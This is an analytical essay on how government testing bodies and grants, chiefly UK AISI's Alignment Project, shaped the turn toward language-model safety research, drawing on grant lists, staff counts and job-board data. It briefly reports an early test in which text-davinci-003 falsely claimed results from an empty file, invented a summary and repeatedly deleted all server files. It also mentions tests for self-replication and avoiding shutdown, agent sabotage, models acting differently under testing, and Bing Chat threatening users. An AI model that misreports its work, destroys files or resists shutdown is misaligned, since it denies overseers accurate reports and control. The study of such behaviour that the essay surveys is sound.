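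The fund looks for ways to stop AI systems from acting dangerously, or to design systems that don't try to act that way. A call for proposals from a Canadian partner, CIFAR's *Fonds d'alignement* (2025), lists 11 research areas. Five are mainly theoretical: information theory and cryptography, complexity theory, economic and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory. Four mostly involve work on existing models: interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), benchmarks, training and elicitation methods, and experiments in monitoring and red-teaming. The other two are cognitive science and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

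AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas the AI safety community "currently underrates". *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad". Both remarks are consistent with the field having already shifted towards experiments, though neither shows why it did.

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and that 60 projects won grants. It describes three of the 60. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more, TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) describes another, and the ELLIS study of test awareness is the seventh. Brooks describes four others that CIFAR funds as part of the Alignment Project, but does not make clear whether they count towards the 60.

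| Researchers | Subject | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Bergemann, Morris and colleagues | How an AI system adapts to its users, and what it should remember or forget | Theory |
| Van Roy | How training can produce a dangerously misaligned system | Theory |
| Duchi, Van Roy and Johari | What data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences | Probably theory |
| Smolin and Dworczak | Misalignment and trust between people and AI | Probably theory |
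| Jin (CIFAR) | Guarantees for groups of AI agents, using game theory | Theory |
| Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping | Models that behave differently during tests | Experiments on language models |
| LawZero | "Scientist AI", a system designed to have little agency of its own | Other: system design |
| Silverstein and Ganguli | A training method with more predictable results | Other: theory and training experiments |
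| Kahn (CIFAR) | Simulated physics data for testing theories of how models learn | Other: theory and data |
| Kong (CIFAR) | Whether corrective training can make a deployed system safe | Other: statistics for training |
| Jiang (CIFAR) | Very rare failures in language models | Other: statistics for testing |

By this classification, five of the 11 projects are theory, one consists mainly of experiments on language models and five are neither. The boundaries are debatable. Jiang's statistical work, for instance, is theoretical but is meant to improve tests of language models.

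The share of theory projects among these 11 isn't a reliable estimate for the whole fund, because AISI picked its three to illustrate the range of the portfolio and universities publicise their own professors. If all 11 are among the 60, the fund could include anywhere from five to 54 theory projects. The sample still shows that a government testing body funded a substantial amount of work that won't produce a score for any model on the market.

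The fund is also evidence that grants can attract researchers. Economists at Yale, MIT and Toulouse won grants for theoretical work on AI alignment that some of them might not have proposed otherwise. If so, grants can presumably attract computer scientists to model testing as well.

It is less clear how long this support will last. In February the UK government announced a second round for the summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, AISI said on its website for *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. Testing contracts end too, but each new model gives officials a reason to buy more tests, and there is no similar recurring demand for theory.

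### Theory inside the institute

AISI's own researchers also do theoretical work, notably on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or weaker system judges between them. Researchers hope the judge will recognise a mistake when a capable opponent points it out, even if the judge could never have found it alone.

For readers who want to learn about debate, AISI recommends a 2025 paper by Buhl and colleagues, who sketched a safety case based on it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument depends on four claims:

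- The agent has become good at debate.
- An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- The agent stays honest while the company uses it.
- The company can tolerate occasional errors.

Testers could check the first claim by having the agent debate. The second is much harder to test, because an agent that had learned to confuse the judge might also win. Supporting it requires both a mathematical argument that the debate's rules reward honesty and evidence that a real agent and judge behave as the argument assumes. A safety case can therefore create demand for both theory and tests.

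### Today's models and future systems

AI safety was a speculative field for much of its history, and a theory that makes no predictions about any real system can be wrong for years without anyone finding out. Measurement can correct such speculation, which is why Yann LeCun backed the British institute. Even an inconclusive result can help. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues didn't settle whether models help novices, but it gave both sides something more specific to argue about.

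Measurement can also correct complacency about what AI models can do. When Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network, anyone who had thought in 2025 that this was years away had to change their mind.

The objection is that these results concern existing systems, while some of the worst risks may come from future ones. AISI itself considers today's methods for training and controlling AI "likely insufficient for the systems of tomorrow". Researchers can train a model organism to deceive people and test whether they can detect the deception, but this doesn't tell them whether a future system would start deceiving people by itself, or would do so in the same way.

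Two of the fund's advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, favour provable guarantees for this reason. Lincoln wants solutions that hold up under "optimization pressure", meaning a capable system searching for any way round them. A tester can try only some of those ways, whereas a proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions. A real AI system may not satisfy them, however, and checking whether it does again requires experiments.

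The value of today's tests depends on how closely future systems resemble current ones. If dangerous systems turn out to be larger language models trained in familiar ways, the tests will be useful practice and many of the findings may carry over. The findings may be of little use for systems that work differently. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave this uncertainty as a reason for contributing to the Alignment Project. It wanted to back work that would still be useful if current techniques stopped improving with size.

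Theoretical research also takes longer than testing. A government with a good team can test a new model within weeks of receiving it, but theoretical research takes years, and more funding can't shorten that to weeks. If the government waits to fund this research until tests show that current methods have stopped working, the results may come too late.

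## How much of the turn to language-model research this demand explains

Government demand probably strengthened the turn to language-model research, but it did not start it. Researchers were testing language models for dangerous abilities before any government had a team to do it. Governments then hired some of them, adopted their methods and paid for more of the same work. In 2025 the main public bodies employed roughly an eighth to a sixth of the people in AI safety organisations.

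If government demand drew researchers to language models, we would expect them to have started studying the risks listed in official mandates, and some to have left conceptual work for testing. We would also expect less testing when a government stops hiring testers or buying evaluations. The evidence on these predictions is patchy, and some of it counts against them.

### Testing before the institutes

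ARC Evals, the team that became METR, started in 2022. Barnes (2023) described its work in a talk, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, given when OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which predates GPT-4, was still one of the most capable public models. Her team wanted to know whether a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They wrote a small program that let a language model run commands on a server and hand subtasks to copies of itself, then had the model attempt parts of these tasks.

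One task was to improve that program by adding a reminder of how much text the model could still take in. Text-davinci-003 sensibly searched the code for the relevant passage and saved the results to a file, but the file was empty. The model still wrote that it had found matches and made up a summary of them. It also repeatedly deleted all the files on the server.

UK AISI's testers still work in much the same way, with a threat model, software that turns the model into an agent, and people who read what it did. But Barnes already hoped to write good standards before policymakers got much involved, persuade some friendly companies to sign up to them, and then ask governments to make them compulsory. The prospect of public demand may therefore have encouraged some of the early work, even though no public testing body existed to pay for it.

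The list of evaluations on METR's website begins with GPT-4 and Claude on 17 March 2023, the month before Britain announced its taskforce. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues, argued that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities and for a tendency to use those capabilities. At the time, the taskforce's department had only one frontier AI researcher.

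The British government was adopting a line of research that others had begun. Its Frontier AI Taskforce hired researchers who had worked at DeepMind or Microsoft, or at safety groups such as Redwood Research and the academic Center for Human-Compatible AI. Paul Christiano, who had co-founded ARC, joined the taskforce's advisory board.

Government demand for model testing could still have made language-model research grow. METR lists no further evaluation until August 2024, then three in 2024, 11 in 2025 and seven in the first nine months of 2026. The increase came after the institutes opened, which fits this explanation. But METR marks 19 of the 22 entries as partnerships and the other three, all on Chinese models, as having no company involvement. Access to companies' models probably explains more of this list than any government contract does.

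### The size of public testing

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed count of the field. McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find AI safety organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many full-time staff each had. His 2022 estimate for the field was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical people. His 2025 estimate was about 600 technical and 500 non-technical.

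Adding up his list of active technical organisations gives these totals:

| Main subject | Full-time staff, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Mixed technical research, mostly experimental | 210 |
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 |
| AI security | 21 |
| Mathematical or conceptual theory | 13 |
| Other | 47 |

The first figure is at least 10 too high because he listed one organisation, Apart Research, twice. The theory figure is probably too low, since a mathematician who works alone on AI safety at a university would not appear in a list of organisations.

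Evaluation groups had about a sixth of the technical staff: 50 people at UK AISI, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research. If UK AISI were counted at its current figure of about 100, the share would rise to between a fifth and a quarter, although some of its staff work on alignment or control instead of testing. The number of evaluators would also be closer to the "few hundred" specialists that Brundage and colleagues estimated.

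McAleese's non-technical list includes another 85 people from public bodies: 50 at the European AI Office, 25 at UK AISI and 10 at the US centre. Adding UK AISI's 50 technical staff gives 135 people out of about 1,100, or 12%. The larger figure for UK AISI raises that share to 16%. Excluding the money for study participants, the British and European testing contracts might pay for another 60 people at about £130,000 a year each. On these fairly generous assumptions, governments were paying for about a fifth of the field.

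McAleese's 2022 model, made before the institutes existed, predicted 484 technical staff in 2025, and he counted 620. UK AISI's 50 would account for more than a third of the 136 extra people, and the three evaluation groups together for almost three-quarters. These shares are a poor measure of this demand's effect, however. He included more organisations the second time, so part of the gap comes from better counting. METR and Apollo might also have grown without any government interest in their work.

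His count leaves out people who work on AI safety outside organisations known for it, such as a doctoral student who studies jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) in an ordinary computer science department. It also includes some overcounting. He lists 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. One academic who commented on the analysis expected the omissions to outweigh any overcounting, in which case the government share is lower than a fifth.

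The timing also fits an older trend. McAleese found that growth in technical AI safety sped up around 2020, three years before Britain set up its taskforce. His estimate is rough because he assumed each organisation had always been its present size, but their founding dates show the same acceleration.

### Who was advertising jobs

Job advertisements are another measure of scale, and they separate employers better than a headcount does. The careers charity 80,000 Hours runs a job board for people who want to work on problems such as AI risk. It posted an average of 63 AI jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, according to its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025). The monthly number rose through 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached a new high in January 2025.

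Non-profits posted the most jobs over those two years, but companies and governments both overtook them briefly in early 2024. Governments did so just after the British and American institutes opened, as the hypothesis would predict. Companies were also hiring more in those months, so the two effects are hard to separate. The charity had also got better at finding jobs to list, which would make the market seem to grow faster than it did.

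In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, Zurek (2026) analysed the board's AI safety and security jobs from March 2023 to March 2026. She sorted employers into four types and left out many small companies. The last column below counts jobs that the board tagged for both research and software engineering, the closest match to hands-on experiments with models.

| Employer | Jobs | Share of all jobs | Research and software engineering |
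|---|---|---|---|
| Six AI companies | 645 | 18% | 111 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 440 | 12% | 43 |
| Public institutions | 386 | 11% | 60 |
| – UK AISI alone | 215 | 6% | 45 |
| Universities | 229 | 6% | 23 |
| Not classified | 1,954 | 53% | 125 |

UK AISI was a big employer for such a small field. It posted almost as many jobs as Anthropic, which posted 253, and about one in eight of the jobs that combined research with software engineering. But the six companies posted two and a half times as many of these combined jobs as UK AISI did, so a student choosing skills to suit the job market would have had good reason to learn to experiment on language models even without UK AISI.

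These figures count job advertisements rather than people hired. One advertisement can fill several posts, and an employer can advertise the same post twice. Zurek kept "expressions of interest", which UK AISI uses a lot, in the data, although she believed they were few overall. Senior jobs often go to people the employer approaches privately. 80,000 Hours lists only the jobs it thinks will help reduce large risks, so it may be better at finding them at organisations it knows well.

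Comparing the two sources also suggests that McAleese undercounted the companies' technical safety staff. He gave Anthropic 40, OpenAI 15 and Google DeepMind 30. Anthropic alone advertised 253 jobs in three years, although many of the jobs the companies advertised were in information security, which he might reasonably leave out.

### Did researchers follow the mandates?

The risks that researchers test match the ones in official mandates, but researchers identified at least some of them first. Barnes was studying self-replication in early 2023, and a year later UK AISI included it among its subjects for testing. She also named two dangers that her team didn't have enough people to study: a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, and one that pushes large numbers of users in a particular direction. Both are now in the European Code of Practice, and the Commission has bought tests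 for them.

This suggests that officials took their concerns largely from people who already had them, then paid for work that the researchers couldn't staff. A match between research topics and mandates therefore can't establish whether the mandates shaped the research or the reverse, but dates would help. For example, if the number of papers on manipulation had been rising steadily since 2021 and kept rising at the same rate after the code came out, it would be hard to credit the code with the increase.

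Interpretability is a problem for the hypothesis because it makes up a large part of the turn to language models, yet governments created much less demand for it. Official mandates mostly cover what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Most interpretability work is on language models, and in McAleese's count the field had more staff than evaluations did. Goodfire, an interpretability group that started in 2024, had 29 people, nearly as many as METR.

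### Where the testers came from

There were too few theorists to fill the new testing jobs. McAleese's list has about 13 people at active groups devoted to theory, while the evaluation groups employed at least 100. Even if an equal number of theorists had already left for testing, most testers must have come from elsewhere, such as other experimental research, industry or university courses. Many of the taskforce's first recruits, for example, came from AI companies and groups that already did experiments.

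The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its mathematical work on idealised agents, was the largest theory group in the list, with about ten people on that work until 2024. McAleese records the end of that programme and lists MIRI from the same year as an advocacy group with five people. Judging by these figures, it moved from theory to campaigning rather than to testing models.

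Public demand could also have influenced people at the start of their careers. Someone who would have become a theorist in 2018 might have gone straight into testing in 2024, and a count of job changes would not include them. Training programmes are the obvious place to look for such people.

MATS, one of the largest training programmes, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that the programme has had 446 fellows and that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. Around 10% have co-founded organisations, including Apollo Research. Its mentors come from UK AISI and METR as well as the big AI companies, and each fellow gets $12,000 for computing. A mathematician might use little of that money, so the programme seems to expect many fellows to run experiments.

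In a wider study, *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Clay found a similar rate. He examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of alumni from nine fellowships and estimated that about 80% were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. If that is right, governments were not the main employer of these alumni. But Clay calls the result preliminary. He used AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide what counted as AI safety. The profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni, and people who left the field may be less likely to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn.

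Neither figure separates testing from theory, and neither does an earlier survey, *MATS alumni impact analysis*. It found that 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One of them described their work as "prosaic agent foundations" at MIRI, so the categories include conceptual research. The programmes could fill this gap with little effort by asking applicants what they plan to study and asking again two years later.

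### The American retreat

In 2026 the US centre stopped recruiting and, by November, had stopped publishing its research. There is no sign of the general fall in testing that should have followed if public demand keeps the field going. METR raised more money and hired, European contracts began, Britain promised UK AISI another £120 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI offered places to embedded evaluators.

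This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because so much other demand was rising. The American centre was also small, with a budget for 22 to 33 people, and it was recruiting and publishing less even though its allocation had not fallen. Even if it had closed, the loss would have been hard to see in a field of several hundred testers.

SecureBio had a contract for biological tests with the US centre and later won a share of the European work. If it kept all its staff through 2026, that could mean either that it never depended much on government funding or that one government's funding had replaced another's. Its income by source for each year would show which.

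Public job listings don't help much either. The 80,000 Hours job board has shown 15 open roles in the US government, but that count covers biosecurity and nuclear security as well as AI. A sharp cut at UK AISI, which employs many more people, would be a better test, especially if company and philanthropic funding stayed level. Researchers could then compare British testers with similar people in countries where nothing had changed.

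### Other causes, and how to separate them

The turn to language models probably began because the models became capable and easy to study. Barnes's team needed only a small amount of code to turn a public model into a rough agent. She said that a few years earlier it would hardly have made sense to ask whether a model could replicate itself. By 2023 her team could watch a model try, see which steps it got right and guess what the next model might be able to do. That gave researchers a reason to work on language models whether or not governments wanted the results.

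Other causes then pushed in the same direction:

| Cause | Evidence for it | What would separate it from public demand |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap access to capable models | Researchers tested public models before the institutes opened | Growth in language-model research in countries with and without a public testing body |
| Hiring by AI companies | The six companies posted 2.5 times as many research-and-engineering jobs as UK AISI | Career histories, with the date on which each person changed subject |
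| Philanthropy | Donors fund METR and many other non-profits | Grants by year and subject, including rejected applications |
| Misbehaviour in real models | Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023 | Dates of papers on each kind of failure, set against incidents and new mandates |

The causes also affect one another, so assigning each a precise percentage is unrealistic. A donor may fund an evaluator because a government has promised to use its results. A company may hire testers because it expects a law. Better models probably increased all the other kinds of demand, including public-sector demand.

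How much governments contributed also varies by part of the field. UK AISI had half the people in McAleese's evaluation groups, so without public money there would probably be far fewer full-time testers. Governments probably had much less influence on interpretability, or on how companies train their own models to behave. In language-model research as a whole, they seem mostly to have reinforced an existing trend, and only fairly modestly in 2023, when they had just begun to hire.

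The best data for measuring that reinforcement may already be in UK AISI's files. Its Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for 60 grants. Someone could compare what the winners were working on two years later with the work of applicants who narrowly missed, who should be similar in ability and interests. If the unsuccessful applicants found other money and did the same research, the grants changed little. The 17 organisations that lost the British cyber and autonomy contract would allow a similar comparison for testing. Both comparisons could show how much difference public money made after the turn began, but not why it began, because it was well under way by 2025.
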